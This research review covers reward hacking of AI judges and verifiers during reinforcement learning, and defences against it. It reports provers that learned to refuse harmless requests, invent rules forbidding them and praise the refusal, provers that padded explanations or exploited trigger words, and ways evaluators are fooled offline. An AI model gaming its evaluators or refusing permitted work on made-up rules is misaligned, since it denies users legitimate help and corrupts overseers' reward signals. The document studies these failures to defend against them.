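| Small judge | How it learned | Agreement | High scores from gpt-oss-120b after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, direct | Scores only | 87.8 | No |
| Qwen3-14B, direct, with written criteria for each request | Scores only | 89.7 | No |
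| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Own reasoning, rewarded for correct scores | 85.1 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Own reasoning, rewarded for correct scores | 86.0 | No |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

Nearly every prover ended with close to the maximum score from its own judge. Provers trained against a direct judge fooled only that judge, and their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually dropped. A larger direct judge raised the peak and delayed the drop but didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also penalized the prover for moving away from its original behavior, but none of the four penalty strengths they tested helped.

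With the judges that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and steeply after that. The gold standard was giving top scores to useless responses, although the curves alone make the problem look solved. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the outputs from a prover based on Llama-3.1-8B and found the same trick in all of them. Each output refused a harmless request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added text praising the refusal.

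The judging instructions already told gpt-oss-120b to give a very poor score to any output written to win a high one. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to stop this trick, but it still got past the judge.

The Llama-based prover also did well on creative writing with a judge that was not used in its training. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prover scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software and mathematics questions. A second Llama-based prover, trained against a small judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Liu and colleagues note that provers built on the two Qwen models did not score as high.

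### Closer copies and better transfer

The 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning agreed with it about as well as the 8-billion-parameter judge that had developed its own, at 85.9 against 86.0. But only the smaller judge led to outputs that gpt-oss-120b accepted. One inference, which Liu and colleagues do not draw in these terms, is that transfer depended on whether the copy reached its verdicts in the same way as gpt-oss-120b, which a test on ordinary responses doesn't reveal.

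Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on shorter reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, and provers trained against these versions earned lower scores from gpt-oss-120b. Scores were lowest with the version trained on the shortest reasoning, which averaged 43 tokens (word fragments) instead of 982. But imitation wasn't always enough. Provers trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the same reasoning still lost gold score as training went on, perhaps because such a small model copies the reasoning badly.

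Another explanation also fits the results. A judge that is hard to fool may leave the prover only with tricks that fool most judges. This would explain the GPT-4.1 result, since none of the small judges had imitated that model. Wang's data give this explanation some support. He tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge on wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Llama accepted answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge at or slightly above its usual false-accept rate. For answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges, the rate rose by 7% to 36% of the distance between the usual rate and 100%. Wang's scoring program had misread some correct answers in this second group as wrong, so the upper figures may be too high.

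Either explanation makes a second judge less reassuring for an operator. Checking a trained model with gpt-oss-120b would have exposed every prover that had trained on a direct judge, but it would have approved those that had learned the more general trick.

Liu and colleagues sampled the small judges at a temperature of 0.7, so a reasoning judge could reason differently each time it saw the same output. This randomness did not protect it, probably because training favors whatever scores well on average, and a trick that works under most seeds is rewarded almost as much as one that works under all of them. The experiment is a weak test of randomness, though. The reward was the average of the possible scores weighted by the judge's probabilities, so only the reasoning was random. Liu and colleagues also didn't run a comparison at temperature 0.

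### Which errors training can reach

Agreement on ordinary responses failed to predict which judges would cause trouble. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit that did better, in a much simpler setting. The prover explains the decisions of an access-control program, which allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can find every smallest set of features that settles a given decision. Each explanation can then be given an exact score, which falls if the explanation leaves out features that mattered or names ones that didn't.

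Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against flawed versions of this check, and also scored every output with the exact check. One flawed version rewarded an explanation if the features it named were enough to settle the decision, even if some were unnecessary. The prover learned to pad its explanations, which came to name seven or eight of the ten features when three would have been enough. In one run, the score from the flawed check ended at 0.940, while the exact score on new cases fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

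| Check used in training | Exact score after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |
| Ignores superfluous features | 0.667 and 0.639 in two runs |
| Measures only whether the relevant features appear | 0.692 |
| Looks only at the stated decision | 0.714 |
| Random misreading of 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random misreading of 15% of features | 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs |

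The check that looked only at the stated decision failed in a different way. Every output stated the right decision, so they all got the same score. This left the algorithm nothing to compare, and the prover learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreading also hurt by wasting good training signal, but it didn't teach the prover to pad.

The run with a language model as judge ended level with the exact control, whose two runs averaged 0.871. Arunkumar and colleagues had half expected the judge to fail because it scored the prover's first explanations too generously. But their audit measures how often a check prefers the worse of two explanations, and this judge's rate of only 9% predicted that it would not fail.

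That result does not show that model judges are safe in general. Claude Haiku, the judge, only had to report which features an explanation named, and an exact program did the rest of the scoring, so the prover could gain little by being persuasive. The experiment was also a single run that stopped after 150 steps, while the provers in Liu and colleagues' experiments needed at least 700 steps before their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose sharply.

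The audit's test cases help explain its success. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote several kinds of explanation, including padded ones, so the test cases already included the trick that the model later learned in training. By contrast, Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 responses from ordinary models, few of which would have refused a harmless request and then praised the refusal. The audit also had only ten features, so an explanation could name only 1,024 possible sets, while an auditor of free text has no comparable list.

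Compared with the exact control, training against the check that ignores superfluous features produced a loss of 0.218 in the original experiment and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten further runs with different software and models. The loss was positive every time and clearly larger than chance in seven of the ten. In one case the loss appeared only when the prover started out more competent, possibly because a weak prover doesn't find the trick in the time it has.

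### A model trained on its own verdicts

A prover that serves as its own judge starts with a perfect copy of the judge, which should be the worst case. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The original model stayed fixed as the judge while a second instance trained on its verdicts. The judge saw only the final expression, so the prover couldn't sway it with commentary.

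The experiments tested four sets of judging instructions. Under three of them, the prover eventually found wrong expressions that the judge accepted, so the reward rose but puzzle-solving did not. Under the fourth, which was the most explicit about what to check, training closely followed a run that used an exact checker, and both runs improved by about 20%.

New instructions fixed this judge but not gpt-oss-120b, probably because of the task. Checking a Countdown answer takes only a little arithmetic and comparing numbers, so if the judge follows explicit instructions, there are few ways to pass except solving the puzzle. No instructions can reduce judging an essay's quality to steps like that. Simonds and colleagues also found the successful wording by revising their instructions to remove false accepts, so one success in four is weak evidence of how well a first attempt would work.

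A judge that made mistakes still helped on harder problems. As the judge on a set of simple integrals, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected about 10% of answers, but the prover improved. On qualifying questions from the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest, a prover that wrote its own practice problems and trained on its own verdicts reached 43%, eight points above its starting score. Its score then levelled off, which Simonds and colleagues attribute to the fixed judge.

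Simonds and colleagues also paired a prover that scored 50% on the contest questions with a judge, GPT-4o, that scored only 42% itself. The prover reached 67% and was still improving when they stopped because of the cost. GPT-4o was less sensitive to the wording of its instructions and harder to exploit. They leave open whether models will get better at exploiting judges faster than judges get better at noticing. The prover that deceived gpt-oss-120b had about a fifteenth as many parameters, so being much larger than the prover doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice.

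### Aiming at the verdict

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to building any agent whose goal is to be evaluated highly. His essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* considers a system in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. An actor that aims for the highest estimate has an incentive to choose a plan that makes the grader wrongly report an enormous number. To prevent this, the grader would have to be right about every plan the actor could find, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Turner doubts that anyone can build such a grader.

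Turner's alternative is an agent that itself values diamonds. Such an agent also makes mistakes when it evaluates plans, but a plan that only corrupts its estimate would produce no diamonds, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. Turner clarified in the comments that he objects to optimizing a grader's output instead of having the value, not to planning.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that human brains choose plans in roughly the way Turner warned against, and doubted that anyone could build a generally intelligent machine that didn't. He also argued that Turner's alternative hides the conflict, because the agent would decide for itself which plans count as errors and might see a clever idea where its programmer sees an exploit. In his view, Turner's arguments rule out only simple graders that never change.

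Turner answered that people don't search every possible plan for the one they would rate highest. They think for a while, decide whether more thinking is worthwhile, and avoid lines of thought they expect to mislead them. Another commenter gave the example of a language model writing in praise of a company. The most positive of five drafts will probably be a reasonable essay, but a search through all possible texts for the most positive one might well end with the word "good" repeated for pages. After talking further with Byrnes, Turner attributed much of their disagreement to his own unclear writing and revised the essay.

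Every judge in these training experiments was fixed, so they all fall within the part of the argument that Byrnes accepts. They don't show that the trained models had a good verdict as their goal. The training algorithm searched for behavior that the judge would approve, and a model can learn to refuse and praise its refusal without aiming for that approval. This limits how far Turner's alternative can help an operator, because an agent has to get its values from some training process. If a fixed judge supplies the reward, that process will favor behavior the judge wrongly approves, whatever values the designers intended.

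One participant in the discussion accepted that ordinary reinforcement learning is also an unbounded adversarial search, but thought it might be safe because it is slow. A full run of 1,200 steps took Liu and colleagues about 120 hours on 64 graphics processors, half of them running the judge. At that rate, scores from gpt-oss-120b began to rise steeply after three to four days.

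## Checks that survive rehearsal

A training run that needs three or four days to find a judge's weakness will still find it if nobody changes the judge in the meantime. An operator can make rehearsal less useful to the prover, or remove the errors that rehearsal would find. Which approach works depends on the kind of error. New random coins protect against random errors, such as a spot check that misses a false claim or a verdict that changes with the sampling seed. They do little against systematic errors, which depend on the output's content.

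| Defence | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the answer, then draw the check | Yes | No |
| Derive the check from the answer with a secret key | Yes, if a single try rarely passes | No |
| Limit attempts and the detail of verdicts | Yes | Only by slowing the search against the live judge |
| Give the judge information the prover lacks | Partly | Partly |
| Use exact checks and test them for bugs | Yes | Yes, apart from bugs the tests miss |
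| Train the verifier against provers | Partly | Yes, apart from tricks the training provers miss |
| Run the prover on the verifier's machine | Yes | No |

### Fixing the answer before drawing the check

In the spot check of 10,000 claims, unlimited rehearsal on a separate copy did not help the prover, because the live verifier drew its 300 positions after the report arrived. The operator of an AI judge can do the same by allowing no changes after submission and waiting until then to choose which passages to read, which tests to run or which calculations to repeat.

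This works best when every wrong answer has a known chance of failing the check. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised such a check for matrix multiplication. To test a prover's claim that C is the product of the matrices A and B, the verifier picks a random column r of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. A wrong C passes with probability at most one half, whatever the error is, so it passes five independent checks at most one time in 32. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, five checks take at most 150,000 multiplications, while recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes a million.

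Zhang and colleagues use this check to show how splitting up a review can help a person with limited attention. Given the mental effort they assume for each task, five of these checks meet their error targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not.

Reviewers also like to ask follow-up questions, and a dishonest prover can use its answers to steer them toward harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues keep the guarantee by giving each round a fixed probability of a random check. In the earlier example of a conference schedule with 20 requirements, the organiser needed 59 passes to keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. If each round instead has a 50% chance of a random check and is otherwise spent on a follow-up question, a faulty schedule can pass a round with probability 0.975, and the review needs 119 passes.

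Longer reviews also reject honest provers more often. A reviewer who mistakenly fails one sound item in a hundred would pass a faultless schedule 55% of the time with 59 checks and 30% of the time with 119.

If the check is a model's verdict and only its sampling seed is drawn late, the protection is weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that when a neural network uses random choices as a defence, even an exponentially large range of choices may not make attacks much harder, because an attacker can search for inputs that fool the network under a moderate number of them. An output that passes under half of all seeds has about a one in a million chance of passing under 20 random seeds. If a prover keeps only outputs that its copy of the verifier accepts under 20 seeds, the wrong outputs that remain will therefore mostly be ones the model accepts under most seeds.

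### Deriving the check from the answer

An operator who lets provers resubmit can use a secret key to derive the check from the answer, as the repaired cryptographic verifiers do. The key and the answer together determine which passages to inspect and the judge's sampling seed. In the report with 10,000 claims, this keeps the prover from working out which positions the verifier checks.

The key doesn't make a weak check strong. With 300 checks, a prover with 100 false claims still needs only about 21 versions of the report on average before one passes. Checking 3,000 claims cuts the chance for each version to about 3 in 10^16, so a prover who tried a trillion versions would have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting one through. But the verifier then has to read ten times as much, and a report with only ten false claims still passes about 2.8% of the time, so the prover needs about 35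 tries on average.

An operator might do better without a random sampling seed. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) finds that randomness can make a machine-learning defence more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying, and recommends avoiding it whenever possible. Suppose a judge accepts a borderline output for 20% of seeds and draws a new seed for each submission. An attacker who submits the same output ten times then has an 89% chance of getting it accepted at least once.

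If the verifier derives its seed from the text, the prover gains nothing by resubmitting the same text, because the verdict will be the same. But the prover can change a comma to get a new seed, so the operator still needs to limit attempts. The advice against randomness doesn't apply to choosing which passages to inspect. If the verifier can't read everything and its choice of passages is fixed, the prover can learn which ones it skips and put errors there.

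Randomness might also make a systematic error too unreliable for training to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model did not learn to exploit a trigger that fired only half the time. But the reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues studied could produce different reasoning each time they judged the same output, and provers still exploited them.

### Limiting attempts and what each verdict reveals

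A much weaker check is enough when the prover gets only one attempt. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) converted a proof system that lets a cheating prover search offline for favorable challenges into one that gives the prover a single attempt, which the verifier observes. They lowered the security level from 128 bits to 40, and the honest prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. The speedup came partly from the lower security level and partly from no longer having to encode and hash the whole proof.

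If a prover gets several attempts, its chance of getting a false report accepted depends on the detail in each verdict as well as the number of attempts. Suppose the verifier checks a fixed hidden sample of 3,000 claims and answers only "accept" or "reject". The prover can choose each report based on earlier verdicts, but each verdict has only two possible values, so a plan for 20 attempts contains fewer than 2^20 different reports. Each report with 100 false claims has about a 3 in 10^16 chance of passing, so the chance that the prover gets any such report accepted is at most about 3 in 10 billion.

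If the verifier also tells the prover how many checked claims were false, each verdict can take up to 3,001 values. The same bound then exceeds 1 by the sixth attempt, so it guarantees nothing. Even with plain verdicts, a high limit on attempts is dangerous when the sample stays fixed, because a prover that adds its false claims three at a time needs about 100 attempts to get 100 of them accepted.

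The limit also fails if a reset turns back the counter. The operator can store the count on a separate server or in memory that no snapshot restores. The operator must also increase the count before releasing the verdict, or the prover could read the verdict and cut the connection before the count changed. The count should cover everyone working on the same task, since a prover with ten accounts could otherwise make ten times as many attempts.

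These limits also affect honest provers, who lose feedback and may have no second chance after a wrong rejection. They are impractical during training, which can require more than a million scores and works better if those scores are gradual. An operator who wants to ration access to a live judge therefore has to use a different judge for training. The prover can still learn from the training judge and practice on a private copy without restriction, and how much of this works on the live judge depends on how well it transfers.

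### Giving the judge information the prover lacks

A prover with the judge's weights and prompt still lacks a full copy of the judge if the live judge is also given a reference answer. The prover can use its partial copy to rehearse sounding convincing, but not to check whether its answer matches the reference.

Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders should cheat*, measured how much such information improves a judge's accuracy. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, the judge picks which of two responses people preferred. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 88.1% of the time without help and 94.4% with written guidelines for each category of prompt. The guidelines raised the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash from 82.1% to 88.0%, about the same as Pro without them. Some of the guidelines came from rated responses in the same categories used to test the judges, so part of the gain may not carry over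 to new material.

Zhou and colleagues also tested judges on 269 questions about images, using reference answers, guidelines and image captions. Gemini Pro's agreement with human ratings more than doubled, and the reference answers helped most.

Extra information reduced some biases more than others. Zhou and colleagues measured how often Gemini Pro made grading errors linked to three biases, with and without the extra information. With it, the error rate fell from 20.0% to 9.1% for the bias toward formatted text and from 73.3% to 63.6% for the bias toward longer answers, but went from 43.3% to 45.5% for the bias toward the model's own answers. A reference answer may therefore help least when the prover and the judge are the same model.

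None of these tests trained a prover against the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run that shows a reference helps only if the judge compares the answer with it. The judge was supposed to do so but tended to accept generic openings. The prover learned to exploit this, and 94% of its outputs became just the words "Thought Process:".

The reference can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded mathematical reasoning steps. Good references are expensive to produce, and there may be nobody to write one for a task that no available expert can do.

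Open-ended tasks often have a rubric, a list of criteria, instead of a reference answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two provers trained on medical questions, one using a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other using a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the prover trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The prover trained with the strong verifier reached 0.316 at the end of its run, and its score was still rising.

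The stronger verifier, gpt-oss-120b, still credited some criteria that a panel of other models rejected. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers these experiments, add that judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A better verifier can apply a rubric more accurately, but it can't add criteria that the rubric omits. Liu and colleagues' provers also learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b.

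### Testing exact checks before training

Exact checks can eliminate systematic errors when the task has a precise definition of success. In practice, these checks are software, and a prover can exploit any bugs in them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, looks for these bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many misleading or malformed inputs to see which it mishandles.

Ray wrote deliberately flawed verifiers, and a strict version of each, for answers to arithmetic problems, short Python programs and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software). A generator produced wrong outputs of known types, such as a solution that mentions the right number but ends with a different one, or a program that prints the expected result without returning it. Across ten runs, the flawed verifiers accepted an average of 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of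 wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none.

Ray also added the fixes one at a time, which shows which ones mattered most.

| Output | Share of wrong outputs accepted as each fix was added |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic answer | 83% when any first number counts; 23% after requiring a marked final answer; still 23% after rejecting contradictory answers; 0% after tightening the numerical tolerance |
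| Tool call | 87% when only the required fields are checked; 75% after checking the tool's name; 37% after checking the values; 25% after rejecting extra fields; 12% after rejecting duplicate fields; 0% after requiring an exact format |
| Program | 55% when printed output counts; 26% after requiring a returned value; 0% after adding hidden tests |

A limit on attempts would not have made up for these bugs. Ray ran 100 searches each for arithmetic and tool calls, drawing on a fixed pool of answer templates. Within two queries, 94 of the arithmetic searches and 98 of the tool-call searches had found a false accept, and all of them had within four. In a longer search that kept and altered the best-scoring templates, the flawed arithmetic verifier gave an average reward of 0.967, although only 15% of the answers passed the strict verifier.

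The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Ray chose the bugs, the wrong outputs and the fixes, so the strict verifiers faced only tricks that their author had foreseen. The searches also used templates instead of training a language model.

Tests of existing software were more informative. Math-Verify, a widely used checker of mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 outputs that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer, so the disagreement is partly about what format to require. A checker built on the SymPy algebra library accepted all 40 correct outputs and none of the 60 wrong ones, but it could read only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 bad tool calls because it couldn't read any of them, which would look like a perfect result to an operator who checked only for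 false accepts.

A similar problem appeared in real training with *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that uses both exact checks and a language-model judge. On search tasks, an agent learned to put increasingly complicated code into its answers until the judge was overwhelmed and accepted them. Adding a general check of the answer's style stopped this in later runs. *Gaia2* also tested its verifier by altering correct action sequences, with some changes that should affect the verdict and some that should not. An operator can test any judge this way if some correct outputs are known.

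Exact checks can be cheap to repair. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated process that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60 in total. In another study, hardening the graders of AI agents cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

Rewriting the problem can expose a shortcut that the ordinary check rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which the model should find a general rule, but the checker only tests whether it labels the given examples correctly. Trained models learned to list the labels instead. A verifier that also tested each answer on a rewritten puzzle with the same structure kept the reward close to the true score. Changing the check helps against a systematic error here because the shortcut depends on details that the rewriting changes, while a genuine rule doesn't depend on them.

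Strict checkers also reject good work, and a second checker can recover some of it. One method that Gupta and Joshi survey uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that the exact checker rejects. This improved the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. But the small model can accept wrong answers that the exact checker had correctly rejected, and the study did not report how often this happened.

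### Using an expensive check sparingly

When it is impractical to run an exact check on every output, the operator can run it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums of decimal numbers, where they could plant an error in the verifier and still measure the true score. One flawed verifier accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python".

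Models trained with the "Certainly" flaw put the word in front of mostly correct working, and their accuracy levelled off below what they reached with an exact verifier. With the "python" flaw, models learned to write code and invent its output, and their accuracy fell close to zero. When the flaw only made accuracy level off, using the exact verifier in one step out of ten was enough to restore most of the progress. Preventing the collapse seen with the "python" flaw took an exact check every second step. Even then, models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

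The same experiments suggest which flaws an operator should fix first. Egashira and colleagues trained a model with each of many short phrases as the trigger. Accuracy collapsed when the phrase was already common in the untrained model's outputs and the outputs containing it were worse than average. Rare phrases that appeared in bad outputs tended to disappear during training and did little harm. An operator could therefore sample the untrained model, apply the exact check to the sample, and look for flaws that the model's wrong answers already trigger. The operator would need to know the flaws already, and the experiments covered only small models and one simple task.

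### Training the verifier against provers

An operator who doesn't know a judge's flaws can let provers find them, then train the judge to reject what the provers find. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers searched a judge's likely outputs for short strings that made it accept bad answers, then trained the judge on those strings. When a prover was later trained against the judge, false accepts averaged 42 over ten runs, down from 655. Retraining the judge also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it across two datasets. But a new search found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

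Reddy and Karmakar refitted a verifier on the outputs it selected, which follows the same idea. Each repair covers only the tricks found so far, so the operator has to keep searching for new ones.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this contest into a method of training both parties. The verifier is trained to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover is trained to make it answer "yes", whatever the truth. The prover therefore benefits from giving evidence the verifier can check when the true answer is "yes", and from finding a message that deceives the verifier when it is "no".

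Whether this leads to a sound way of checking depends on who chooses a strategy first:

- If the prover goes first, it does best by sending messages that reveal nothing about the answer, because the verifier would use any information against its false claims. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".
- If the verifier goes first, before seeing the question, it has to choose a procedure that works against the prover's best response. At equilibrium it accepts every true claim that comes with the right evidence and no false ones.
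- If both choose at once, a sound procedure is an equilibrium, but so is ignoring the prover entirely, since neither party can then do better by changing alone.

The verifier must also choose its rule before it sees the question. Otherwise it could adopt whichever rule is right for that question, "answer yes" or "answer no", and learn nothing about checking evidence.

The verifier can commit to its procedure first and still draw its check last. It tosses any coins the procedure calls for only after the prover has studied the procedure and submitted an answer. A verifier at the equilibrium stays sound even though the prover could rehearse freely. But the theorem assumes that training could produce a perfect verifier, which nobody can guarantee for judging essays or advice.

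Calculating the best response to every possible verifier takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn and then tested whether the verifier was sound. They froze the verifier and trained the prover further, then optimised individual messages directly to make the verifier accept. Both tests give the prover the kind of access it would have with a private copy of the verifier.

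In one task, a small image contained a plus sign in one of two colors, and the prover argued for the same color every time. The verifier could inspect only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look. The verifier learned to accept only when it found a plus sign of that color there. When the claim was false, the prover pointed to the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected the claim.

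After the prover's extra training, every claim the frozen verifier accepted was true. With directly optimised messages, 99% of the claims it accepted were true. A verifier that had trained with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim in the same tests. High accuracy during training would not have revealed this weakness, because a verifier can also succeed by noticing habits in the prover's messages that happen to give away the answer. Anil and colleagues caution that their tests might miss bad proofs that are hard to find.

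In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used the method on math problems, where the prover had to choose an answer and write a solution that a weaker verifier could check. Zhang and colleagues report that people with limited time also found these solutions easier to check. Training one model to be both correct and checkable can make it less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the legibility tax by dividing the work between a solver and a translator. The solver is trained only to get the right answer, and the translator turns its solution into a form the verifier can check. At the game's equilibrium, the translation is both checkable and faithful to the solution. In experiments, training was stable and there was no legibility tax. A faithful translation of a wrong solution is still wrong, so the verifier has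 to be able to detect the mistake.

A verifier's knowledge limits what this training can achieve. Sedoc and colleagues note that a language model near the limit of its competence may miss a flawed argument or reject a good one. Their approach worked well on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions, where the verifier knew enough to keep challenging the prover over many rounds.

Operators can also watch for signs that a prover has begun to exploit its evaluator. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers found a pattern in a small model's internal activity that tracked its use of a shortcut. By giving less credit to outputs that showed the pattern, the researchers reduced the share that exploited the evaluator from 99.9% to 24.9%. The share of correct programs rose only from 1.2% to 12.0%, and the method requires access to the prover's internal activity.

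Few of these repairs have strong supporting evidence. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false accepts during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

### Rewinding the prover

A verifier that runs the prover on its own machine can do the rewinding itself. Guan and colleagues let the verifier save the prover's state, ask one question, restore the state and ask another, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. In a test with a simple image classifier, the verifier confirmed a majority vote over 67 million of the classifier's answers by looking up about 80 of them. The method treats the classifier's answers as correct and works only when changing a small share of them would not change the result. The prover must also have no outside memory, because it could use notes stored there to remember earlier questions after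 its state was restored.
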